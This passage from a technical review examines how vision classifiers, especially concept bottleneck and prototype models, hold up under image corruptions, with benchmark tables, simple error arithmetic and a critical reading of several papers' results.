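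The last of these is the weakest evidence, since a distortion can make images hard to classify even if the training data includes it. The first two show that web collections contain such corruptions, but not that training on them caused the good scores. A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once on the full web collection and once with the blurred, noisy and compressed pictures removed.

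LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five intensities.

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random blocks of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels out of alignment.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short line segments, each with the average colour of the area it covers.
- Geometric shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars over the picture.
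- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

On average, the shapes and stickers cover more than 60% of the object at the lowest intensity and more than 90% at the highest.

The task is to choose among 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities.

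| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ViT-L, CLIP (OpenAI) | ViT-H, CLIP (LAION) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
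| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 55.4 | 64.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance | 97.2 | 93.6 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal models, which take text and pictures as input and answer in words. Li and colleagues gave them the list of categories and asked for a one-word answer. Both scored well below the best dedicated vision models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current multimodal systems perform.

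The human scores come from 19 students working in a darkened cabin. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, then the student had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students practised on different distortions, so the test distortions were also new to them. They classified 11,400 pictures in the main sessions. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions. If so, the "best human" column combines several people's scores and is a somewhat generous measure of human performance.

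The best models are much more accurate than people on the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers, and about as accurate on the other distortions. Li and colleagues suspect that on the stickers some models use the bits of background still visible when the object is almost completely hidden. The EVA models also trained by filling in hidden patches of pictures, which may have prepared them for occlusion. Models and people tend to fail on different pictures. Their agreement in mistakes was between about 0.15 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce and 1 means identical mistakes. The high scores are therefore evidence that the models are accurate under strange conditions, but not that they recognise a bird by the features a person would name.

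To check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H in the table on the distortions themselves. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaic. (For shapes and stickers, the paper's averages do not match its breakdown by intensity, so those gains are uncertain.)

ImageNet-C is still useful, however. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on it, about five in six pairs ranked in the same order on ImageNet-C and LAION-C (Kendall's tau = 0.66).

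### Does robustness grow with scale?

The success of large models on LAION-C seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who conclude that corruption robustness does not necessarily grow with model or data size. They plotted mCE against the number of parameters for 35 backbones. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, mCE fell roughly in a straight line up to about 100 million parameters and then flattened. In the MaxViT family, for example, increasing the size from 69 to 119 million parameters lowered mCE from 49.1% to 46.5%, but a further increase to 212 million lowered it only to 46.0%.

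Pretraining on a larger dataset did not always produce a more robust classifier. ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, had a lower mCE when pretrained on two billion LAION pictures (50.3%) than on the far smaller ImageNet-21k (61.8%). The larger ViT-L had a higher mCE with LAION (48.3%) than with ImageNet-21k (39.7%). The training procedures also differed, as did the patch sizes of the two ViT-L models, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the data.

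Li and colleagues test how well the best models handle distortions they are unlikely to have seen, while Wang and colleagues measure how much each increase in size improves robustness. Their results agree where they overlap. A ViT-L from OpenAI, pretrained on 400 million images, and a ViT-H with twice the parameters, pretrained on two billion, had nearly the same mCE in the survey (35.2% and 35.8%) and nearly the same accuracy on LAION-C (57.8% and 57.3%). Also on LAION-C, a ViT-B pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-21k dataset scored 47.1% and one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, although the second divided its images into coarser patches.

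In the survey's results, mCE fell from 50.3% for ViT-B to 39.8% for ViT-H with LAION pretraining, and from 37.5% to 28.6% between the base and large versions of BEiTv2. These gains from larger models are too big to call "negligible", as the survey does. Its conclusion is more careful, stating that size and data help, but not enough to justify the extra resources. That is a judgement about efficiency, so someone who only wants the most robust backbone may still choose a large one.

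For large networks, training method seems to matter at least as much as size. EVA-CLIP-18B has 18 billion parameters and DINOv2 has about one billion. In the DINOv3 comparison, their clean accuracies are within a point of each other, but DINOv2's mCE is almost nine points lower.

If Li and colleagues are right about familiar corruptions, ImageNet-C also overstates the benefit of web data. That would strengthen the survey's doubts about scale. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about models pretrained on web collections.

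### What changes corruption robustness

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of pictures under their original labels. Features that the alterations destroy become less useful for reducing the training error, so the network relies on them less. AugMix also penalises the network when its predictions for the original and altered pictures differ. *Suppress and Diversify* reports that AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 72.8% without hurting clean accuracy. AugMix also lowered mCE from 79.4% to 74.8% on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, so here the gain did not depend on the test resembling ImageNet-C. PRIME, which makes the alterations as varied as possible, reached an mCE of 57.5% on ImageNet-C with the same architecture, according to figures Wang and colleagues collected from the literature.

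The training schedule affects robustness even when the training images stay the same. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), the group behind *Suppress and Diversify*, studied this in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. They attached linear classifiers at different depths of a ResNet-50 and found that AugMix and two other popular training methods narrow the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy almost entirely in the deeper layers. In a smaller ResNet, the first layers' features were most stable under corruption early in training and became less stable later. They therefore reset the first layers to an earlier state partway through training and updated them only slowly from then on. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 43.1%, and adding stronger augmentation raised it to 46.5%.

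Pretraining on a varied collection exposes the backbone to many viewpoints, lighting conditions and levels of image quality. Features that identify gulls across the whole collection are then less likely to require a sharp photograph. The data used later in training can also matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared two ViT-L models that were both pretrained on LAION and finished on ImageNet, one of which also trained in between on ImageNet-12k, a larger set of labelled photographs. The model with the extra stage had an mCE of 40.0%, against 48.3% for the other, while its clean accuracy was only half a point higher. Distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, is another way to benefit from a large collection. A distilled BiT-50 had an mCE of 52.8%, against 70.6% for the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned in the usual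 way. Part of that gap reflects better general accuracy, since the distilled network was also nine points more accurate on clean images.

Architecture determines which parts of a picture the network can combine. An early convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels, whereas attention, the central operation of a transformer, lets each patch draw on all the others. This may allow information from a less damaged area to make up for a badly damaged one. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, the transformer MaxViT-B had an mCE of 46.5% and the slightly larger convolutional ResNeXt-101 had 52.9%. But Wang and colleagues note that studies of attention have had conflicting results, and some of the advantage may come from the newer training procedures that usually accompany transformers. Much smaller design changes also help. BlurPool smooths the feature maps before the network shrinks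 them, so that fine noise does not turn into false coarse patterns, and a ResNet-50 with this change had an mCE of 58.1%. Architecture can also affect one corruption more than others. *Edge Reliability Gap* cites a study of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues in which architecture strongly influenced sensitivity to blur.

Adaptation at test time adjusts the network to the corrupted pictures without using their labels. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each feature and divide by a stored standard deviation, both computed from clean training pictures. Fog lowers contrast throughout the image and shifts the features, so the stored values no longer fit. Re-estimating them from a batch of foggy pictures corrects much of the shift. One version combines the statistics of the training and test pictures, and it brought ResNet-50 to an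 mCE of 62.2%. The method needs a batch because a single picture gives a poor estimate, and the pictures in the batch should share roughly the same corruption. It would therefore suit a wildlife camera on a foggy morning better than a website where people upload unrelated photographs.

### Comparing like with like

These effects are large enough to distort a comparison between interpretable and black-box classifiers. Suppose a paper compares a CBM built on ConvNeXt-base with modern training to a plainly trained ResNet-50. The backbones alone differ by 23 points of mCE, so the CBM would probably look more robust even if its concept layer made it somewhat less so. The two classifiers need the same backbone, training data and augmentation before anyone can attribute a difference to interpretability.

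A comparison of two classifiers' robustness has to start from the same weights, because networks with the same architecture can differ in robustness. The ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues tested had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 68.0%, almost nine points lower than the plainly trained ResNet-50. The comparison should also use the same image size, and if one classifier adapts at test time, the other should too.

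This is easy to arrange for a post-hoc CBM. The DINOv3 comparison already provides the black-box model, a linear classifier on a frozen backbone. A researcher can insert the concept layer between the same backbone and a new linear classifier, train on the same clean photographs, and test both models on the same corrupted files. Any difference then comes from the concept layer and the last layer fitted to it. With a backbone as strong as DINOv3, corruption lowers the black-box classifier's accuracy by only about four points. A CBM whose clean accuracy was further below the black-box classifier's than that would therefore make more mistakes on corrupted images, even if corruption did not lower its own accuracy at all.

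Designs that retrain the backbone, such as jointly trained CBMs and ProtoPNet, are harder to match with a black-box classifier because learning concepts or prototypes changes the features. The black-box classifier should start from the same pretrained weights and train for as long on the same altered pictures. If it keeps the original frozen backbone, any difference could come from the interpretable model's extra training. The experiments with ResNet-50's first layers suggest that such training can add several points. The control that Hoedt and colleagues used, a bottleneck trained without concept annotations, would also be useful here. Repeating each training run with different random starting points would show whether a difference of a point or two is larger than chance would produce.

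## Why might an interpretable design help or hurt on corrupted images?

A matched comparison can show whether an interpretable classifier is more robust than a black-box one, but not why. Either result is plausible. A concept layer might discard the effects of fog along with other irrelevant detail, or it might predict several concepts incorrectly, which could then make the label wrong. A classifier that scores parts of the image might average noise away, or it might select the noisiest patches. Simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate of the size of these effects.

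### What a concept layer can filter out

In a strict CBM, the label predictor receives only the concept scores, so a change to the image cannot affect the predicted label unless it changes those scores. If a light mist shifts hundreds of the backbone's features but not the concept scores, such as those for "grey wing" and "hooked beak", the model still classifies a herring gull as a herring gull.

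However, the last layer of a black-box classifier also filters its input, because it computes weighted sums of the features, and any change that cancels out in those sums has no effect. A post-hoc CBM computes concept scores as weighted sums of the features, then species scores as weighted sums of the concept scores. The species scores are therefore also weighted sums of the features, and a black-box linear classifier on the same backbone could produce exactly the same ones. With k concepts, the post-hoc CBM can use only k directions in feature space. It is more robust only if fog disturbs those directions less than the ones an unrestricted linear classifier would have learned. That seems plausible for a large patch of colour such as a grey wing, but less so for the shape of a beak, which a little blur can erase.

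Koh and colleagues sketch a formal argument for bottlenecks in a simple case, where the concepts are noisy linear functions of a d-dimensional input and the label is a noisy linear function of the k concepts. They compare the excess error of an independently trained CBM with that of a standard model, meaning the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. With unlimited training data,

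excess error of CBM / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and the label. Suppose there are a tenth as many concepts as input dimensions. If the concepts have a tenth of the label's noise variance, the CBM has at most 18% of the standard model's excess error. If they are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to 55%. This supports the idea that a few reliable concepts make learning easier. But the formula assumes that the concepts contain everything relevant to the label and that test images resemble training images, so it does not cover a model that first meets fog at test time.

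Sharing concepts between species might also help. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, while a concept that applies to 20 species has about 1,200. The larger group will include more variation in lighting, distance, focus and background. How much this helps with corrupted images depends on whether some of those photographs are hazy or blurred. A black-box classifier's backbone also learns from photographs of every species, so the benefit of sharing concepts is smaller than one would expect from these counts.

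### How misread concepts affect the label

The main argument against concept bottlenecks is that errors in the concepts carry through to the final prediction. Suppose a classifier uses ten concepts and misreads each with probability p, independently of the others. All ten are right with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. The classifier is much more likely to succeed if its last layer can tolerate two wrong concepts than if it needs all ten to be right.

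| Chance of misreading each concept | All ten right | At most two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 68% |

How many concept errors a real last layer can tolerate depends on the categories. If two species of gull differ only in leg colour, misreading that concept is enough to make the model confuse them, while errors on other concepts may do no harm.

Published results on clean photographs show that the independent-error model is too simple. The independently trained CBM of Koh and colleagues got 3.4% of its 112 concepts wrong, or about four per bird. If those errors were independent, it would get every concept right for only 2% of birds, yet it identified the species correctly for 76%. The last layer may tolerate several errors, or the errors may be concentrated in a minority of pictures. If they all occurred in the 24% of birds that the model misidentified, those birds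 would average about sixteen errors each. Some concentration is likely because every bird of a species has the same annotations, so a model that mistakes a crow for a raven will tend to get wrong all the concepts that distinguish the two species. The averages do not show how much each explanation contributes.

In the experiment with reshuffled backgrounds, the CBMs predicted about 7% of concepts incorrectly, or eight per bird, and misidentified about half the birds. A seemingly small error rate for concepts can therefore accompany a large error rate for labels.

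Fog makes errors occur together because it lowers the contrast of the wing, beak and breast at the same time. Suppose a wildlife camera is in thick fog one day in ten, and the classifier misreads each of its ten concepts with probability 0.01 on clear days and 0.41 in fog. The average error rate is still 0.05, as in the first row of the table, but all ten concepts are right in 81% of pictures, compared with 60% if errors were independent, and at most two are wrong in 92%, compared with 99%. Nearly all the pictures with more than two errors are taken in fog, where the classifier misreads about four concepts per picture and a last layer that tolerates two errors succeeds only 15% of the time.

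When errors are more common, clustering can raise or lower the success rate, even with a tolerant last layer. At an average misreading rate of 0.2, independent errors give a success rate of 68%. If half the pictures have a rate of 0.05 and half have 0.35, success falls to 63%. If three quarters have a rate of 0.05 and the rest have 0.65, it rises to 74%, because the errors are concentrated in pictures that would mostly be misclassified anyway. Average concept accuracy under corruption is therefore not enough to predict label accuracy.

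Errors can also occur together because concept predictors rely on the wrong parts of the image. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) test this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by masking one concept's region and measuring how much the score changes for another concept whose region does not overlap it. They also adversarially alter pixels outside a concept's region, and compare the scores of real images that share the same concept value. They find that many concept-based models in use are affected by irrelevant regions, even when the training data contains no misleading correlations.

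A branch across a gull's tail could therefore change the score for "hooked beak". Relying on other parts of the image could occasionally help, since a predictor that has learned which wings and beaks go together may give the right answer when a branch hides the beak. Raman and colleagues still consider this reliance a defect, because the score no longer reflects whether the concept is present and is less robust to changes elsewhere in the image.

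### Averaging patches and choosing the best match

Region-based designs combine many local scores, and the method they use affects how much noise changes the result. BagNet averages the evidence from all patches, while ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype. Suppose both use a 7 × 7 grid, and noise adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to each of the 49 patch scores. Averaging divides the standard deviation of the error by √49, or 7. Taking the highest score favors patches with large positive errors. If no patch matches the prototype and all 49 would score the same without noise, the noise raises the highest score by about 2.2 on average.

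An upward shift of 2.2 does harm because it doesn't affect every species equally. A patch that clearly matches its prototype usually scores highest even without noise, so its error averages close to zero. A prototype with no true match gains almost the full 2.2. Noise therefore narrows the gap between real and spurious matches. For example, a lead of 4 for the right species shrinks to about 1.8.

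Averaging also dilutes evidence found in only one place, so it is not better in general. The table gives the chance that the right species outscores one wrong species in this simple model. The right species scores 4 higher on only one patch in the first row, and 0.5 higher on every patch in the second.

| Evidence for the right species | Average of 49 patches | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, by 4 | 66% | 96% |
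| All 49 patches, by 0.5 each | 99% | just under 80% |

Best-match scoring would work well for telling apart two gull species that differ only in the beak, while averaging would be better for species whose plumage differs all over. Real part-prototype networks combine the two to some extent. ProtoPNet, for example, adds up the best matches of ten prototypes per species.

The assumption of independent errors is again doubtful. Even if pixel noise is independent, neighbouring cells in a deep backbone draw on overlapping areas of the image, and noise can shift the features of all cells in a similar direction. If the errors of any two patches have correlation r, the average has a standard deviation of √(r + (1 − r)/49). With r = 0.2 this is 0.47 instead of 0.14, and even with an unlimited number of patches it would not fall below 0.45. Fog and low contrast affect the whole image, so averaging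 may protect against them much less than the factor of seven suggests. The model also leaves out that prototypes come from clean training images, so a corruption that moves all features away from them can weaken the true match as well.

An occlusion affects only some patches. If a leaf covers 5 of the 49 and the evidence is spread evenly, averaging loses about a tenth of the evidence. Best-match scoring loses nothing if the leaf misses the matching patch, but if the leaf covers the beak, the beak prototype's best match will be a less similar patch. The leaf could also resemble part of another species. Best-match scoring would count that false match in full, whereas averaging would divide it by 49. Averaging is still vulnerable if the evidence from a single patch can be arbitrarily large. ProtoPNet's similarity formula has a maximum, which limits the harm from any one patch.

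### Hidden information in concept scores

The filtering argument depends on a concept score containing only information about its concept. Most CBMs use soft scores, such as a probability of 0.97 for "grey wing", which can also contain other information. If the score is typically 0.93 for herring gulls and 0.97 for common gulls, a user would read both as "grey wing", but the last layer can learn to tell the species apart from this difference. Fog that lowers a common gull's score from 0.97 to 0.93 would then change the predicted species while the displayed concept stayed correct.

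Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Here, Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the label.

- Task leakage means that I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The representation is more informative about the species than the true concept is.
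- Inter-concept leakage means that I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The representation of "grey wing" is more informative about, say, the beak than the true wing colour is.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage by predicting the label from only the few concepts least related to it. If predicted concepts do this better than the true annotations, they must contain extra information about the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) instead defines scores based directly on the two inequalities. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports such scores for four designs, from one training run each. Task leakage was 0.052 for a plain CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic CBM, which represents concepts as distributions. An energy-based CBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label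 from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the predicted label depends only on the concepts.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested how corruption affects leaked information. They added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and then replaced the models' predicted concepts with the true values. Once all concepts were corrected, plain CBMs were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but concept embedding models were still much less accurate on noisy images. Since the concepts were correct, the remaining errors must come from the other information in the vectors, which these models compute from the noisy image. This is good evidence that corruption can affect predictions through leaked information even when the concepts are correct.

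The leak's effect on accuracy is less clear when nobody corrects the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built a model that reduces the leaked component when its concept predictions are uncertain, as they tend to be on noisy images. On a version of CUB with a quarter of the usual concepts and noise in 5% of the pixels, it reached 29.7% accuracy without corrections, against 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Both models reached about 74% on clean images. Limiting the leak recovered around 6 of the 50 points lost. Misread concepts, or leaked information that the new model failed to block, may explain much of the rest.

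Eliminating leakage can also lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In the 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on 22 CUB concepts. An independently trained CBM with little leakage had an accuracy of 47.6%, while one with 500 extra unlabelled features had 73.3%. The second model predicted the concepts about equally well, and interventions still improved its accuracy, because its training also penalised label errors made when all concepts were set to their true values. These results are for clean images, and Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may make interventions less effective when the images change. But the leaky model was almost 26 points more accurate, so a corruption could reduce its accuracy considerably more and it would still make fewer mistakes.

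### Compression without readable concepts

If a bottleneck helps because it discards irrelevant information, its contents do not need to be readable. The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck (CEB), a training method from 2020, provides a test of this. Fischer introduced it in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, which attributes part of networks' poor robustness to their retaining too much information about the training data. For an image X, label Y and internal features Z, the method aims to maximise

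I(Z; Y) − e^(−ρ) · I(Z; X | Y)

The first term rewards information about the label. The second penalises any information in the features beyond the label, such as the haze behind a gull. A lower ρ means stronger compression. In practice, training adds random noise to the features and pulls each image's features towards a learned average for its class. No noise is added at test time.

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, tested the method on ImageNet-C. For each network they chose the ρ that gave the best accuracy on clean images, so they did not tune it on the corruptions. The table shows some of the results, in percent. AutoAugment is a training method that alters images with automatically chosen combinations of operations.

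| Network | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, CEB | mCE, ordinary | mCE, CEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 77.0 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-50, AutoAugment | 22.5 | 21.9 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.4 | 21.6 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| ResNet-152, AutoAugment | 20.7 | 19.9 | 57.4 | 55.0 |

CEB improved both measures for every network. Better clean accuracy explains only part of this, since the plain ResNet-50's accuracy drop also shrank, from 36.9 to 34.1 points. Its error fell by nearly 8 points on each of the three noise corruptions, but by only 1 or 2 on defocus blur, frosted glass and pixelation. AutoAugment alone lowered the same network's mCE by more than 12 points, so compression had the smaller effect.

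An experiment on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 suggests that compression contributes to the gain, although networks trained with noisy features may also become used to noise. Two CEB networks, both trained with added noise, had an mCE of 61.2% with weak compression (ρ = 5) and 52.0% with strong compression (ρ = 0). Fischer and Alemi note that the version of AutoAugment they used there included changes in brightness and contrast, which are also test corruptions, so the figures are not comparable with those in other papers. The comparison between the two networks is still informative, but it is only one pair. The success of the network at ρ = 0 is also puzzling, because every network with ρ below 1 in the main CIFAR-10 series failed to learn at all.

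Compression may work less well on a frozen backbone, which is what a post-hoc CBM uses. In *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025) trained CEB and two related methods on top of a frozen network. This mostly lowered clean accuracy, whereas Fischer and Alemi had raised it by training whole networks. The methods on the frozen network did improve resistance to adversarial perturbations, but they were not tested on corrupted images.

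The features in a CEB network do not correspond to readable concepts such as wings or beaks, so its gains on ImageNet-C cannot come from interpretability. If a CBM is more robust than a black-box classifier, compression could be the reason, and a bottleneck without readable concepts might be just as robust. Readable concepts also do not guarantee compression, because 112 soft scores can carry far more information than 112 yes-or-no answers. The unannotated bottleneck that Hoedt and colleagues used as a control would help separate the effect of interpretability from that of compression, but a fully fair test would also need both bottlenecks to pass the same amount of information.

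## Do concept-based classifiers keep their accuracy?

In the most detailed published comparison, plain concept bottleneck models lost fewer points of accuracy to image corruptions than a black-box network did, but they started from a lower accuracy on clean images and were no more accurate on the corrupted ones. In the same paper, concept-based models did better than the black-box network on a test that changed the background but kept the bird clear.

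### Seven corruptions on bird photographs

*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) tested a standard network and several CBMs on CUB photographs with seven corruptions: Gaussian noise, blur, zoom blur, snow, fog, brightness and contrast. The models used Inception-v3, an older convolutional network, as their backbone and all 312 CUB attributes as concepts. The CBMs included the independent, sequential and joint versions, a concept embedding model, and an autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts one at a time, using earlier predictions to make later ones.

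They also introduced coop-CBM, a model that predicts the species twice during training. One layer computes the concepts from the backbone's features, a second computes the species directly from the same features, and a third computes the species from the concepts alone. Training reduces the errors of all three, so the features have to retain information about both the species and the concepts. At test time, only the species prediction made from the concepts is used.

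A further version adds a concept orthogonal loss,

L = (1 − d₁) + λ·|d₂|

where d₁ measures the cosine similarity between the features of images that share a concept value, d₂ measures it for images that differ in that value, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Minimising L pulls the features of grey-winged birds together and pushes them towards a right angle with those of other birds.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with corrupted accuracy averaged over the seven corruptions. The last two columns follow from the published figures.

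| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Drop (points) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.3 | 63.3 | 19.0 | 76.9 |
| Independent CBM | 76.0 | 62.3 | 13.7 | 82.0 |
| Sequential CBM | 76.3 | 61.8 | 14.5 | 81.0 |
| Joint CBM | 80.1 | 63.4 | 16.7 | 79.2 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 81.6 | 62.8 | 18.8 | 77.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 82.5 | 63.6 | 18.9 | 77.1 |
| Coop-CBM | 83.6 | 64.6 | 19.0 | 77.3 |
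| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 84.1 | 64.9 | 19.2 | 77.2 |

The independent CBM has the smallest drop in accuracy and retains the largest share of its accuracy, yet it correctly identifies fewer birds in corrupted images than the standard network. With the standard network as the reference model, its relative corruption error would be 13.7/19.0, or 72%, which suggests a large gain in robustness. Its plain corruption error would be 37.7/36.7, or 103%, which suggests a slight loss. The second figure is the relevant one for identifying birds in bad weather, and it favors the standard network. Coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss has the largest drop but also the highest accuracy on corrupted images.

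Most of these differences follow from clean accuracy. A straight line fitted to the eight models rises by about 0.3 points of corrupted accuracy for each point of clean accuracy, and every model lies within 0.8 points of it. The standard network is about half a point below the line, and the independent CBM is about half a point above. By the standards of Taori and colleagues, eight models would be far too few to interpret such small deviations, and seven of the eight are concept-based. But the slope explains why the weaker CBMs have small drops. A model that is six points less accurate on clean images would be expected to be only about two points less accurate on corrupted ones, whether or not it uses concepts.

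### Severity and error bars

The averages hide some variation between corruptions. The paper numbers its columns, so the names below are correct only if the columns follow the order in which the text lists the corruptions.

| Corruption | Standard | Joint CBM | Concept embeddings | Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.2 | 63.1 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Blur | 62.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
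| Zoom blur | 56.7 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| Snow | 60.1 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| Fog | 74.1 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 75.8 |
| Brightness | 72.0 | 72.3 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| Contrast | 53.4 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 53.3 |

The joint CBM was better than the standard network on blur and worse on noise and contrast. Each model's seven scores add up to the same total, so the 0.1-point difference between their published averages is due to rounding. The independent CBM scored 61.4% on Gaussian noise, compared with the standard network's 65.2%, and this gap accounts for about half of its total deficit. It was slightly ahead on blur and zoom blur.

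Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou do not state the severity of the corruptions. Their effective strength evidently varied, since the standard network lost 8 points to fog and 29 to contrast. Without knowing the severity, we can't tell whether the models would differ more at severity 5, or whether the independent CBM would overtake the standard network as the corruptions got worse, which is conceivable because its accuracy dropped less.

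The published error bars do not help much either. The averages have none. For individual corruptions, the standard network's seven error bars are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each appearing once, in a mixed order. The joint CBM, the autoregressive CBM and coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss each have the same seven values, also once each, and the joint CBM and coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss even have them in the same order. Repeated training runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the error bars are not a safe guide to how much the results would vary.

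The size of the test set provides a rough substitute. CUB's usual test split has 5,794 photographs, so an accuracy near 63% has a standard error of about 0.6 points for a single corruption. Averaging over the seven corruptions reduces this somewhat, though less than it would if each corruption were applied to different photographs. Comparing models on the same photographs reduces it further. Differences of a few tenths, such as the concept embedding model's lead of 0.3 over the standard network, could easily be chance. The independent CBM's deficit of 1.0 and the lead of 1.6 for coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss are more likely to be real, though neither is large.

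### Animals and tumour images

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou repeated the test on two other datasets. AwA2 has over 37,000 pictures of 50 animal species, with 85 concepts. The backbone for this dataset was a vision transformer. TIL contains maps of immune cells in tumour tissue, which the models had to sort into 13 types of cancer.

| Model | AwA2 clean | AwA2 corrupted | Drop | TIL clean | TIL corrupted | Drop |
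|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 96.2 | 79.3 | 16.9 | 51.1 | 38.4 | 12.7 |
| Independent CBM | 94.9 | 78.4 | 16.5 | 47.4 | 36.6 | 10.8 |
| Sequential CBM | 94.6 | 78.2 | 16.4 | 47.9 | 36.3 | 11.6 |
| Joint CBM | 95.4 | 79.1 | 16.3 | 49.6 | 37.1 | 12.5 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 95.9 | 79.6 | 16.3 | 49.5 | 36.8 | 12.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 96.2 | 79.7 | 16.5 | 51.3 | 38.5 | 12.8 |
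| Coop-CBM | 96.6 | 80.9 | 15.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 12.8 |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 97.0 | 81.5 | 15.5 | 54.2 | 40.9 | 13.3 |

The independent CBM again loses less accuracy than the standard network on both datasets, but it is less accurate on corrupted images. On AwA2 the drops are so similar that the choice of measure hardly matters.

The tumour results are harder to interpret. The 185 concepts come from medical records and include the patient's age and gender and the origin of the tumour. Age isn't visible as a distinct feature in the image, and the tumour's origin is nearly the label itself. Snow and fog also have no obvious counterpart under a microscope. The paper gives two different clean accuracies for the joint CBM, 49.6% in the main results and 47.6% in a later table. The joint CBM retains slightly less of its accuracy than the standard network if the first figure is used,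 and slightly more if the second is used.

A single corruption can also change the ranking. Under altered contrast, the autoregressive CBM scored 25.6% on the tumour images, while every other model scored at least 39.8%. Without that corruption, the CBM's average would be about a point above the standard network's instead of 1.6 points below.

### Does coop-CBM filter out noise?

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou conclude that coop-CBM generalises better than the standard network under every kind of shift they tried, except for contrast on CUB, where the standard network was 0.1 points ahead. They suggest that coop-CBM filters out irrelevant information and noise.

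Coop-CBM has the better average on all three datasets, but if it filtered out noise, its lead over the standard network should grow on corrupted images. With the orthogonal loss, the lead was 1.8 points on clean bird images and 1.6 on corrupted ones, and 3.1 points on clean tumour images and 2.5 on corrupted ones, as one would expect from a model that is simply a little better at the task. The lead grew only on AwA2, from 0.8 to 2.2 points. Even there, coop-CBM made 21% fewer errors than the standard network on clean images and only 11% fewer on corrupted ones.

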